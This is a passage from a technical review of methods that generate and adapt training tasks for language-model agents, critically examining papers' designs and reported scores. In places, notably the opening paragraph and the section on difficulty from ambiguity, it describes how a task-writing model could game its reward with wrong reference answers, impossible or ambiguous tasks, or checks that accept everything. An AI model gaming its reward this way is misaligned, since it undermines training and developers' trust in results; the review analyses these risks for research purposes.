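Very little in this method stays fixed. A penalty keeps the simulator close to its original version, which protects against sudden changes in its behaviour but not against wrong answers. The simulator writes the checks, and its reward depends on how often the agent passes them. It could reach the 50 per cent success rate that earns the full reward by attaching wrong reference answers to half of a batch of easy questions. Because the reward uses the success rate of the whole batch, the simulator could also earn it in full by mixing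 trivial tasks with impossible ones. The batch would then produce no mixed groups, meaning no tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

### A wrapper around an existing environment

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, avoid writing new checks. They leave an existing environment and its check unchanged and place a layer of software between the environment and the agent. The layer has three kinds of component, which they illustrate with an ALFWorld task about putting a clean mug on a desk:

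- A *Stage* carries out some actions before the agent starts. It can hide the mug in a closed drawer to make the task harder, or wash it in advance to make the task easier.
- A *Contract* changes what the agent can do or see. It can cut the description of the room to two sentences, or block the command for cleaning the mug until the agent is holding it.
- A *Chain* joins two tasks and counts the run as a success only if both original checks pass. If the agent solves each of two tasks 70 per cent of the time, independently, it solves the pair 49 per cent of the time.

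A designer model examines five attempts by the agent, identifies the agent's weaknesses, and writes a Stage, a Contract or both. It then tests the altered task with five new attempts and accepts, rejects or revises the change, with at most five rounds of revision. The designer is instructed that an impossible task is as useless as a trivial one. Huang and colleagues paired tasks for Chains at random, outside this process.

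Huang and colleagues tested how well the process controls difficulty on 100 ALFWorld tasks, measuring each with ten attempts. At first, the agent solved most tasks either always or never, and only 6 had a success rate between 40 and 60 per cent. After the process changed the tasks, 80 did. That figure is probably too high, because even if every task had a true success rate of 50 per cent, only about 66 would show four to six successes in ten attempts. The process may have selected some versions because they happened to fall in that range in the same attempts that the paper reports.

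In most of their experiments, a model turns the attempts into short written lessons for the agent to consult, and the agent's parameters don't change. On ALFWorld, the average score was 68.3 per cent with lessons from the wrapped environments, 62.4 with lessons from the original environments and 62.6 with lessons from GenEnv's tasks. Guo and colleagues designed GenEnv to update the agent's parameters, so this comparison isn't a fair test of it as a training method. On SWE-bench Verified, the score was 52.6 per cent with lessons from the wrapped environments and 49.9 with lessons from the originals.

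The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in either the original or the wrapped environments. Wrapping raised its score on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task from 81.4 to 87.9 per cent, but on unfamiliar kinds it fell from 89.6 to 88.8. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 66.0 to 67.4 per cent. They give no standard deviations for these runs, so the two smaller differences could be due to chance.

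Keeping the original check protects the reward from mistakes in newly written checks, though any faults in the original remain. But it doesn't ensure that the environment behaves realistically. Under one Contract for software tasks, the usual command for running tests returns a false message that it doesn't exist. The agent learned to start the tests from inside Python, a workaround for a problem that most real projects don't have. Another Contract silently damages the indentation of source files when the agent uses a common editing command.

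The check must also work despite whatever the wrapper changes. The mug's check does, because it depends only on where the mug ends up. In the airline service, a Stage might sell the last evening seat before the agent starts. A check that compares the whole database with a reference would then fail every attempt unless the reference included the same sale.

The designer can also run out of useful obstacles to add. By the third round on software tasks, the agent passed every attempt on about a third of the training tasks. The designer tried to make these tasks harder, but its changes either had no effect on the success rate or reduced it to zero.

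### Editing tasks that already work

*EvoMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from seed tasks that already have a working check and a successful run by a stronger teacher model. A planning model selects one of the agent's weaknesses and a seed task that could exercise it. A second model then edits the request, the records or both, but leaves the tools unchanged. If the success criteria stay the same, the system updates only the expected values in the check. If the edited request adds or changes a requirement, the system extends or revises that part of the check.

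In one seed task, the agent had to set up 27 university courses, enrol their teachers, upload each syllabus and post an announcement in every course. The agent tended to leave such jobs incomplete. In the edited version, it had to post one combined announcement for each of the 11 teachers, in the first course on that teacher's schedule. The editing model rewrote the check for announcements and kept the others. It then confirmed that the new check accepted a correct solution and rejected six wrong ones, including one with a missing course and one with an announcement in the wrong place.

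Keeping most of a working task limits where new faults can appear. Testing the check on wrong solutions also shows whether it enforces the new requirement.

Gao and colleagues compared 2,400 seed tasks with their edited versions. Another language model judged that 85.7 per cent of the edited tasks required and tested the chosen behaviour, compared with 27.8 per cent of the seeds. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a task counted only if both judgments agreed. The untrained agent's failure rate rose from 24.5 per cent on the seeds to 45.3 per cent on the edited tasks, so its average success rate on the edited tasks was close to half. But it attempted each task only once, so the average doesn't measure how many tasks were at the right level. Mixed groups matter less here because the agent learns by imitating the teacher's successful runs.

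The teacher's success rate fell from 89.7 to 78.9 per cent. If faulty edits caused the whole 10.8-point drop, they could also explain up to about half of the rise in the agent's failures. Gao and colleagues train only on tasks that the teacher eventually completes, giving it extra guidance if it fails at first. This removes impossible tasks, but also any sound task that is too hard for the teacher.

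## Agents that write their own tasks, and how those tasks drift

Gao and colleagues use a stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, for most of the work around the agent. It writes the tasks and demonstrates how to solve them, while the agent, a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters, attempts tasks and learns from the demonstrations. GPT-OSS-120B has a similar role in *Agent-World*, as does Kimi-K3 in the system of Wang and colleagues. In all three systems, the agent's results guide the process, but another model, not the agent, interprets them.

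### What a helper model can teach

Wang and colleagues say one limitation of their system is that the tasks it can generate depend partly on Kimi-K3. They suggest that an agent may have to write its own tasks to get past this limit.

The limit is less strict than it sounds, because writing a task can be easier than solving it. Kimi-K3 has the relevant rules when it writes a task and can correct the solution until every call works, while the agent has to find the same rules during a conversation. When Kimi-K3 attempted the banking tasks it had prepared for the agent's initial training, it passed 28 to 70 per cent of them on the first try, depending on the batch.

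Some of the trained agents outscored their helper. The larger banking agent passed 60.8 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for Kimi-K3, and the retail and airline agents each beat Kimi-K3 by about six points. A smaller banking agent scored only 47.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues report the saved version of each agent that did best on the test, which raises the agents' scores somewhat. In *Agent-World*, the agent with 8 billion parameters scored 8.9 per cent on MCPMark, compared with 4.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, but the 8-billion-parameter agent had also imitated a different model, Doubao-Seed-1.8.

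*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for letting a model write its own tasks. Experts can't write and label enough tasks by hand, and developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to help them.

### One model in two roles

These systems have a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. A single model can fill both roles, with different instructions for each, or two copies of it can take one role each.

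Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, used Llama-3.1-8B for both roles. The proposer first uses the tools to find out what a service contains. It then writes a request, a function that checks the result, a solution meant to be correct, and three meant to be wrong. For a request to exchange a pair of shoes, a wrong solution might return them for a refund. Software runs all four solutions and keeps the task only if the first passes the check and the other three fail. Just 5.2 per cent of the proposed tasks were kept. At that rate, the 800 tasks in the training set would take about 15,000 proposals.

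The model then trained on its own successful attempts at these tasks. Its average success rate in four test environments rose from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2 to 44.9 per cent. Success rose much less in the two customer-service environments, from 8.9 to 13.0 per cent on retail tasks and from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent on airline tasks.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-70B attempted tasks from the same small proposer, and the 8B model imitated those attempts. This raised retail success to 28.9 per cent, so the small model's tasks were good enough to teach retail skills. The weakness was probably in its own attempts at them.

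The proposer received no training in either experiment, so its tasks didn't adapt as the solver improved.

### How Absolute Zero trains

Zhao and colleagues train one model in both roles at once. Every task comes from a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns. If a program reverses a list and doubles its numbers, for example, the input [1, 2, 3] gives [6, 4, 2]. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

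- In *deduction*, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output. Any input that works counts as correct.
- In *induction*, it gets half of a set of inputs and outputs, along with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on the other half.

Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The model uses it to write a first collection of tasks, and then the cycle begins:

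1. *Propose.* The model sees a few tasks from the collection and writes a different one.
2. *Validate.* Software runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs in two runs.
3. *Solve.* The model attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. *Update.* Reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters for both roles. GRPO compares an attempt with others at the same task, but here the comparison is with all results for the same role and kind of task.

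Every valid task joins the collection, even if it earned the proposer nothing.

The solver's reward is for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer reward = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1

With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. This seems to favour the hardest tasks, but the solver will usually fail all eight attempts at a very hard task, which then earns nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average reward is

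(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

| Solver's true success rate | Average proposer reward |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

The average is highest for tasks with a success rate of about 26 per cent. These are considerably harder than the tasks with the highest simulator reward in GenEnv, which have a success rate of 50 per cent.

### Proposers for questions and tools

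Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of one model on reasoning questions that the proposer makes up. The solver's most common answer to a question counts as correct. According to Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|*s* − ½| − penalty for repeated questions

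Here *s* is the share of attempts that match the most common answer. Before the penalty, a question scores 1 if four of eight attempts give that answer and 0.25 if seven do. After three rounds of R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on general reasoning had risen by 3.81 points.

For a tool-using agent, the proposer has to create more than a question. In *Tool-R0* (2026), it also writes a list of tools and the correct call. The proposer trains against a frozen copy of the solver and is rewarded for tasks that are correctly formatted, valid and suitably difficult. The solver then trains on these tasks, sorted from easy to hard. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents with a proposer and a solver, and rewards the proposer less for easy questions as the solver improves. *Agent0* starts with two copies of one model and gives them tools.

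In *SPADE* (2026), one model writes whole executable environments and then learns by acting in them. This raised scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL V4 by 10.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 5.7 points for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) and *From Context to Skills* (2026) apply self-play to skills. In *From Context to Skills*, the skills are written instructions that a proposer and a solver each revise after failures.

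### Difficulty that comes from ambiguity

A success rate shows how hard a task is for the solver, but it doesn't show whether the task is worth learning. A proposer that trains on success rates can therefore move away from the work the agent is meant to learn, which is called task drift. (The same term also describes an agent that departs from its instructions in the middle of a task, which is a separate problem.)

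One easy way to make a task harder is to leave out information. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for help returning "one of my latest orders" without saying which. Suppose the customer has four recent orders and the check accepts the return of only one. An agent that guesses will succeed 25 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate at which the proposer's reward peaks in *Absolute Zero*. A proposer with that reward would therefore receive nearly the maximum for a task that teaches only guessing. A careful agent would ask which order the customer means, but a simulated customer with the same incomplete instructions would have to make up an answer.

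Running solutions doesn't expose this fault. The proposer's own solution returns the order that the check expects, and the wrong solutions do something else, so every verdict looks right. Zhou and colleagues inspected 50 attempts at retail tasks by hand for each version of their tests. Requiring a solution that passes the check removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the share of attempts that passed when they should have failed. A check that accepts everything always meets this requirement, so such checks make up a larger share of those that remain, as with the solvability filter in *Agent-World*. Adding the wrong solutions eliminated those false passes from the sample. Many attempts still failed through no fault of the agent, mainly because the request was incomplete.

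The reward in R-Zero could also encourage ambiguous questions, because a question with two equally natural readings tends to split the solver's answers in half, which the reward favors. Nor can we tell from a falling success rate whether questions are getting harder or just worse. In a training run by Yu and colleagues, the solver's accuracy fell sharply every ten steps, when a new batch of questions arrived. They attribute this to harder questions, which is plausible, but unclear questions would have caused the same drop.

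Wang and colleagues' requirement to quote rules is a more direct remedy, because their reviewer compares each task with the written policy and rejects ambiguous ones. For tasks written before training, the reviewer must also search the bank's documents at least once, so it can't rely entirely on the rules the task writer selected. This method needs a written policy that settles each case, which a bank has but which doesn't exist for requests such as planning a pleasant weekend.

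### Shrinking variety

A proposer may keep writing the same kind of question if it earns it rewards. Yu and colleagues retrained a model with R-Zero and measured the variety of its questions by the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in them. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, even though R-Zero penalises repeated questions. It rose again later, but by then the questions were much longer, and long questions contain more distinct word pairs even if they are all about the same topic.

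The questions also became harder. To measure this, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions from different stages of training and counted how often Qwen3-8B-Base gave a different answer. They conclude that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly because they were longer, but the comparison doesn't hold length constant, so it doesn't establish that length was the cause. An ambiguous question would also count as difficult if the two models answered different interpretations of it.

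Filtering can also reduce the variety of tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the length of the example solution as a rough measure of difficulty. Filtering made these lengths much more alike for tasks written by Llama-3.1-8B, but left nearly the same spread for those written by Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller model can probably write both a correct solution and a correct check for only a narrow range of tasks.

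An agent can improve on a small set of tasks without improving at anything else. Zhou and colleagues trained agents on 200, 400 or 800 calculation tasks and varied the number of attempts at each. More attempts always raised success on the training tasks. As attempts increased, success on the test tasks fell slightly with 200 training tasks, barely rose with 400 and rose steadily with 800.

Yu and colleagues use a small share of human-written questions to counter the loss of variety. Their method, R-Few, gives the proposer zero to five of them as examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both human-written and generated questions of medium difficulty. The generated questions kept roughly the same length and variety throughout training. The table gives average scores on nine reasoning benchmarks.

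| Training | Human-written questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few did slightly better with the larger model than General-Reasoner, which trained on the full set of human-written questions, but fell well short of it with the smaller one. The gain over R-Zero may not come entirely from generating better questions, since the solver also learned directly from human questions and a new rule chose what it practised. When Yu and colleagues left the proposer untrained, the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to the 67.6 it reached with R-Zero. Human questions and proposer training therefore seem to work best together. The paper also describes a reward for staying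 close to the human examples, but the published formula leaves it out.

Replaying old material also protects variety. *From Context to Skills* tests the skill sets from different rounds and selects the one that generalises best, so a bad late round need not determine the result. Gao and colleagues' method can return old tasks to the training set unchanged, partly to preserve what the agent has already learned. Zhao and colleagues reuse old tasks only when the proposer writes too few valid ones to fill a batch, which protects against a shortage of tasks more than against drift.

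Progress doesn't always stop after a few rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a system that trains models to reason about images, an 8B model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds, then to 56.6 per cent after two more. The system turns generated code into images, so proposals that don't compile fail at once. This may help limit drift, although the scores don't show how varied the questions were.

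### Wrong answers that later rounds inherit

R-Zero's voting method is most reliable when the solver already knows the answer. If a solver gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote among eight attempts about 59 per cent of the time and ties another 23 per cent. When it wins, training makes the solver more likely to repeat it, so it will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. The proposer's reward worsens the problem by favouring questions on which the solver's answers are divided, where the vote is least reliable.

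Running a program to get the answer avoids this problem. In *Absolute Zero*, the correct output is whatever Python returns, so the solver's votes can't make a wrong answer count as correct. The test for randomness is weak, since a program that returns one of two values at random has an even chance of returning the same value twice and passing. But a task that gets through this way is an isolated fault.

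SPICE, another method in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, generates questions about existing documents and takes the correct answers from those documents. It averaged 51.4 with the 4B model and 55.4 with the 8B model. R-Few with 5 per cent human data scored 50.7 and 56.7, so neither approach was clearly better. The SPICE figures come from its own report, and the conditions may have differed.

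The answers a model generates for its own training don't have to get worse over time. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labels a set of mathematics questions with its own answers and trains on a selection of these labels. Over three rounds, the labels became more accurate, even as the model selected harder questions. However, the set of questions was fixed, so the model couldn't drift towards questions that were easy to get wrong.

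When generated tasks are used to generate new ones, mistakes can spread without any voting. If each step introduced an undetected fault into 3 per cent of tasks and later steps never repaired one, 11 per cent of tasks would be faulty after four steps and 26 per cent after ten. Wang and colleagues stop at four steps from an original task. They also use the rules to rederive the correct actions for each new task, so an error in one solution doesn't automatically pass to the next.

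Gao and colleagues add accepted tasks to the pool of seeds for later rounds, but the share of valid tasks still rose from 78 per cent in the first round to 88 per cent in the third. The share of candidate tasks that entered training, each with a successful demonstration, rose from 68 to 73 per cent. This is encouraging, since the demonstrations also involved more tool calls in later rounds. But three rounds is a short test, and a fault that the validity checks can't detect wouldn't lower these figures.

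### Tasks that nobody needs

A task can be clear, new and correctly answered but still be of little use. *Absolute Zero* does not favour a program that sorts invoices over one that rearranges meaningless symbols if both are equally hard to follow. This did surprisingly little harm in the tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6, and its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it practised only on programs. Practice on artificial tasks can therefore build reasoning skills that are useful elsewhere.

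An agent can't work out a company's rules, such as an airline's refund policy, by reasoning about lists. Zhou and colleagues found that their agents mostly improved at skills specific to the environment they trained in and gained less in general ability. For service work, the tasks have to stay close to what customers ask for and what the company allows. Even a carefully designed set of tasks can be unrealistic. In the banking tasks that Wang and colleagues prepared before training, most customers make a forbidden request, which is probably a far larger share than at a real bank.

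Seed tasks like those of Gao and colleagues help keep generated tasks relevant. This becomes less effective over several rounds, because a new seed may itself be an edited version of an edited task.

Wang and colleagues also keep the original tasks in training. The share of attempts that goes to generated tasks is at most

ρ = 0.5 + 0.5(*p*₀ − 0.5)

where *p*₀ is the agent's success rate on the original tasks early in a previous run. If the agent solved 70 per cent of them, generated tasks get up to 60 per cent of the attempts. The formula keeps this limit between 25 and 75 per cent, so at least a quarter of the practice always comes from the original tasks. A better agent gets more generated tasks because fewer of the originals still produce mixed groups. In banking there are only 57 original training tasks, so they give the agent a fixed point of reference but cover few of the situations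 that a bank's customers might bring.

The choice of human examples also affects what the agent learns. Yu and colleagues trained models with human questions from one subject at a time and tested them on many. Questions from a subject usually helped most in that subject, although mathematics questions helped broadly and business questions also improved results in economics. A developer training an agent for an airline could therefore use real booking requests as the examples.

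## How the agent is retrained and how much it gains

Once a system has written new tasks, it uses attempts at them to update the agent's parameters. *Agent-World* and Wang and colleagues continue training the agent itself with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on for each weakness, while Gao and colleagues train the agent to imitate a stronger model. The methods differ in what the agent can learn from a failure and in how easily new training damages its old skills.

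### Continued reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works poorly on an agent that almost never succeeds, so both projects that use it begin by training the agent to imitate recorded runs. *Agent-World* then generates 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. Each training step uses 32 of these tasks, with the usual eight attempts at each. GRPO's clipping rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it is 28 per cent higher than before the update, or to lower it once it is 20 per cent lower. The looser limit on increases makes it easier for rare but successful actions to become common. Later rounds continue training from the previous round's parameters, using the tasks that the diagnosis suggested.

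Wang and colleagues, who add tasks without pausing training, reward a success with 1. A failed attempt earns partial credit of

0.3 × (reference actions performed / all reference actions)

An agent that makes four of the five correct changes therefore earns 0.24. The system subtracts small penalties for ending on a malformed tool call, repeating the previous turn's calls and producing very long output. Partial credit lets the agent learn a little from a group in which every attempt fails. If one attempt earns 0.24 and the other seven earn 0.12, the mean is 0.135 and the best attempt has an advantage of 0.105. If that attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 0.77, about seven times as large.

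### A separate adapter for each weakness

Kang and colleagues retrain the agent with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Much of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. An adapter leaves such a matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two much smaller matrices. If *W* is 1,000 × 1,000, it contains a million numbers, while a 1,000 × 10 matrix *B* and a 10 × 1,000 matrix *A* contain only 20,000 in total. The main model in their experiments has about 30.5 billion parameters, and each adapter has about 1.6 billion.

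Each adapter trains on its own tasks. For each weakness, a language model writes a program that generates tasks from a random seed. The tasks keep the benchmark's tools and rules, but success depends mainly on the missing ability. The model's instructions specify tasks that the untrained agent solves about 30 to 60 per cent of the time, with rewards that vary in more than 60 per cent of groups. The adapter then trains with GRPO for up to 40 steps.

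The agent needs different abilities at different moments, so the last stage trains a gate in each adapted layer of the model. The gate reads the layer's current internal state *h* and gives each adapter *c* a weight *p*ₓ(*h*), where *x* stands for that adapter's index. Writing the index as *c*, the layer computes

output = (*W* + Σ_c *p*_c(*h*) *B*_c *A*_c) *h*

When the agent is in use, only the adapter with the largest weight acts on each token. An agent rebooking a flight might use the adapter for structured data while it reads the fares, then the one for precise tool calls while it fills in the payment method. The gates have about 492,000 parameters in total. They learn by imitating recorded responses, with a penalty that discourages always choosing the same adapter.

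### Imitating repaired demonstrations

Imitation makes every token in a demonstration more likely, including the teacher's detours and mistakes. It also can't use failed demonstrations, so the agent learns nothing from tasks the teacher never solves. Gao and colleagues try to fix both problems before training the agent.

When the teacher fails, a model determines whether the fault lies with the teacher, the task, the check or the surrounding software. If the teacher is at fault, the system looks for a "skill", a short written procedure for that kind of failure, or writes a new one. For example, the skill for a read request that Notion temporarily rejects is to retry once, continue with other pages, and not claim to have inspected a page that never loaded. The teacher then restarts the task with the skill, and the system keeps the attempt only if it passes the original check. With the same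 number of attempts, guided retries succeeded on nearly three times as many tasks as unguided ones.

The teacher also redoes successful attempts that contain too many errors or too much unnecessary work. This reduced the average number of tool-call errors from 2.6 to 1.6 and shortened the output by 9 per cent. Avoidable work, by the researchers' own measure, fell only from 31.1 to 30.6 per cent, so the agent still learns from some quite wasteful demonstrations.

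The system deletes the written advice before training, so the agent learns to follow the procedure without being told to. Each round makes three passes through 2,400 demonstrations and updates all 27 billion of the agent's parameters. Wang and colleagues used a similar method when preparing their banking agent's initial training. Kimi-K3 had failed 373 tasks, and it solved 176 of them after getting hints that described the relevant rules but never gave the answer.

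*ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without a stronger teacher. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, works in an isolated computer with files and a command line. In each round, it writes 1,024 candidate tasks and makes eight attempts at each task that passes automatic checks. The system keeps the tasks that the agent solves in one to five of those attempts. The agent first trains by imitating its own successful attempts, then trains with GRPO, which reuses all eight attempts at each task as a group. Reusing them saves computation, but they came from the agent as it was before the imitation stage changed it.

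A round took 2,375 GPU hours. Attempts at candidate tasks took 984 of those hours, more than both kinds of training combined. The attempts used for diagnosis took only 30, so diagnosis is worthwhile even if it helps only a little.

### Keeping old skills

Training on new tasks can change parameters that old skills depend on, an effect called forgetting. *Agent-World* guards against this only with GRPO's general protections, which are its clipping rule and its penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. In the paper's text, later rounds train on "augmented data", which suggests a mix of old and new tasks, but the pseudocode uses only the new targeted tasks.

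The benchmark averages rose in each round, but while the agents became much better at long exchanges, they became somewhat worse at simple function calls. In the part of BFCL V4 with a fixed set of simple calls, untrained Qwen3-14B scored 90.0 per cent and the *Agent-World* agent built from it scored 82.3. The smaller agent, built from an 8-billion-parameter model, dropped from 90.2 to 83.3. The results don't separate the effect of the initial imitation from that of reinforcement learning. The agent that Song and colleagues trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.5, so training on simulated services doesn't have to cause such a large loss.

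Wang and colleagues can detect when the agent forgets how to solve the original tasks, because those stay in training. But generated tasks leave the pool once the agent masters them, so the researchers wouldn't notice if it later forgot how to solve one.

Separate adapters give old skills the strongest protection in principle, because training one adapter can't overwrite another and removing them all restores the original model exactly. But the gate always selects one of the adapters, so they can still interfere with old skills while the agent is working. Kang and colleagues tested the adapters trained for τ²-Bench on ToolSandbox, where the average score rose from 0.411 to 0.482 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.430 after direct GRPO training on τ²-Bench. Both benchmarks test tool use, so the gain is little evidence that the adapters preserve unrelated skills.

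Gao and colleagues, who can reuse old tasks, also counted how many tasks the agent stopped solving. They compared results on 302 unchanged tasks from MCP-Atlas:

| Before training | Tasks | Passed after round 1 | Passed after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 113 | 60 | 65 |
| Passed | 189 | 154 | 155 |

After two rounds, the agent solved 65 tasks it had previously failed and failed 34 (18 per cent) of the 189 it had previously solved. Forgetting may explain only some of those losses, because an agent that solves a task 80 per cent of the time would fail it one time in five even without retraining. Chance also contributes to the 65 gains. Running the original agent a second time would show how many results change without any training.

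On tasks that involve calculation, the score rose from 56.6 to 73.7 per cent in the first round and then fell to 70.7 in the second, while the score on other tasks kept rising. The fall amounts to three tasks out of 99, so it is weak evidence of forgetting.

### How much the scores rose

Every project reports a substantial improvement on its main benchmark. The scores are percentages.

| Project | Benchmark | Before | After | Comparison |
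|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-World*, 14B | MCPMark, Postgres part | 29.5 | 38.1 | None |
| Wang and colleagues, 27B | Banking | 48.3 | 60.8 | 55.8, GRPO on original tasks |
| Kang and colleagues, 30B | τ²-Bench, airline and retail | 32.9 | 48.2 | 37.8, direct GRPO |
| Gao and colleagues, 27B | Toolathlon | 36.9 | 53.4 | 39.8, imitation of fixed tasks |
| Yang and colleagues, 27B | SkillsBench | 46.3 | 57.2 | 52.6, one-pass training with teachers |

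The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, starting points and benchmarks differ. The "before" scores for *Agent-World* and Wang and colleagues come from agents that had already trained on related tasks, while the others come from models without such training.

The starting point matters a great deal in banking. Wang and colleagues report that their method raises the larger model's score from 25.0 to 60.8 per cent, a gain of 35.8 points. Imitation accounts for 23.3 of those points and ordinary GRPO for another 7.5. Replacing the fixed tasks with evolving ones adds the last 5.0. Their other results follow the same order, though the proportions vary:

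| Agent | Untrained | After imitation | Ordinary GRPO | Evolving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 27B | 25.0 | 48.3 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Banking, 9B | 9.2 | 39.2 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Retail, 4B | 73.3 | 75.8 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Airline, 4B | 56.2 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 81.2 |

*Agent-World* reports scores for its own agent and for the one that Song and colleagues trained. Each cell lists the scores at the start, after the first round and after the second.

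| Agent | τ²-Bench | BFCL V4 | MCPMark, Postgres part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-World*, 14B | 60.2, 63.5, 65.4 | 52.4, 54.9, 55.8 | 29.5, 36.3, 38.1 |
| Song and colleagues, 8B | 37.9, 40.2, 41.6 | 47.6, 49.1, 50.0 | 9.5, 13.9, 15.1 |

Both agents improved on all three benchmarks, and the second round always added less than the first. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but the large Postgres gain reflects only a few tasks. Most Postgres scores in the project's main results match what a 21-task set would produce, so a rise of 8.6 points equals about two tasks.

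The more serious problem is that *Agent-World* has no control with the same amount of training. Each round adds new tasks and more updates, which could improve the agent even if the tasks were random. The paper concludes that the loop does much better than "one-pass static training", but its experiment on rounds includes no such run. The gains of the agent from Song and colleagues don't establish this either, because that agent was training in the project's services for the first time and any tasks from them might have helped.

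Some of the reported figures also disagree. *Agent-World* reports that its larger agent's τ²-Bench score rose over the two rounds from 45.3 to 50.5 per cent in the text, but from 60.2 to 65.4 in the table. The rise is 5.2 points in both, so the improvement may be right even though the level is uncertain. In the main results, the agent's retail, telecom and airline scores average 60.9, but the published average is 65.4. As with the smaller agent, the published figure is close to the average of retail and telecom alone.

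GPT-5.2 High, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 2.0 all have higher averages than both agents on all three benchmarks, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the agents consistently outperform strong proprietary models. The larger agent comes closest on BFCL V4, where it scores 55.8 per cent and GPT-5.2 High scores 62.9. On MCPMark overall, it scores 13.3 per cent, while the weakest of the four proprietary models scores 33.3. The larger agent does beat some of them on individual parts of the benchmarks, such as GPT-5.2 High on multi-turn function calling.

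Gao and colleagues match the amount of training. Their control agent keeps imitating the original demonstrations for as many steps as the evolving version trains. The table shows scores at the start and for each of three rounds.

| Benchmark | Evolving tasks | Fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 36.9, 46.6, 50.5, 53.4 | 36.9, 40.8, 40.8, 39.8 |
| MCPMark | 56.7, 60.6, 64.5, 66.9 | 56.7, 57.4, 57.4, 58.2 |
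| MCP-Atlas | 61.0, 68.4, 71.3, 73.6 | 61.0, 65.8, 67.2, 67.2 |

The fixed tasks gave most of their benefit in the first round, while the evolving ones kept helping, so extra updates alone can't explain the result. But by the end, the control agent had trained on the same material about nine times. The comparison therefore shows that fresh demonstrations are better than repeated ones, but not whether the new tasks had to target the agent's weaknesses.

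### Whether targeting causes the gain

The best test of targeting is the set of banking experiments in which Wang and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time. They set aside 40 of the benchmark's 97 tasks for testing, and each agent attempted each of these three times. The last column gives the number of successful attempts, calculated from the percentages.

| Training tasks | Score | Successes in 120 |
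|---|---|---|
| Original tasks only | 55.8 | 67 |
| New tasks written without a diagnosis | 55.8 | 67 |
| Targeted tasks, all written before training | 56.7 | 68 |
| Targeted tasks reused from an earlier full run | 56.7 | 68 |
| 100 untargeted tasks in place of the originals | 57.5 | 69 |
| 486 untargeted tasks in place of the originals | 58.3 | 70 |
| Targeted tasks from partial failures only | 60.0 | 72 |
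| Full method | 60.8 | 73 |

The run without a diagnosis is the most informative because it produced no gain, even though the system could still request harder or easier versions of a task. This suggests that new tasks of roughly adjusted difficulty are not enough to improve the agent.

Timing also seems to matter. When the system wrote all the targeted tasks before training, the easier ones left the pool once the agent mastered them, and the harder ones remained. In steps 31 to 45, every attempt failed in 49.3 per cent of the groups on these tasks, compared with 23.3 per cent for tasks written during training. Reusing tasks from an earlier run caused a similar problem, because the agent met tasks from the end of that run at the start of its own training. Every attempt failed in 42.7 per cent of the groups on reused tasks.

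The comparison with untargeted tasks has two weaknesses. The untargeted tasks replaced the original ones, while the full method used original and new tasks together. The agent had also already practised on the untargeted tasks, since its initial training included 463 demonstrations of tasks from the same set of 486, so it is unsurprising that every attempt succeeded in 54.7 per cent of the groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that what the tasks target matters more than how many there are, but a better control would add the same number of unfamiliar, untargeted tasks to the originals.

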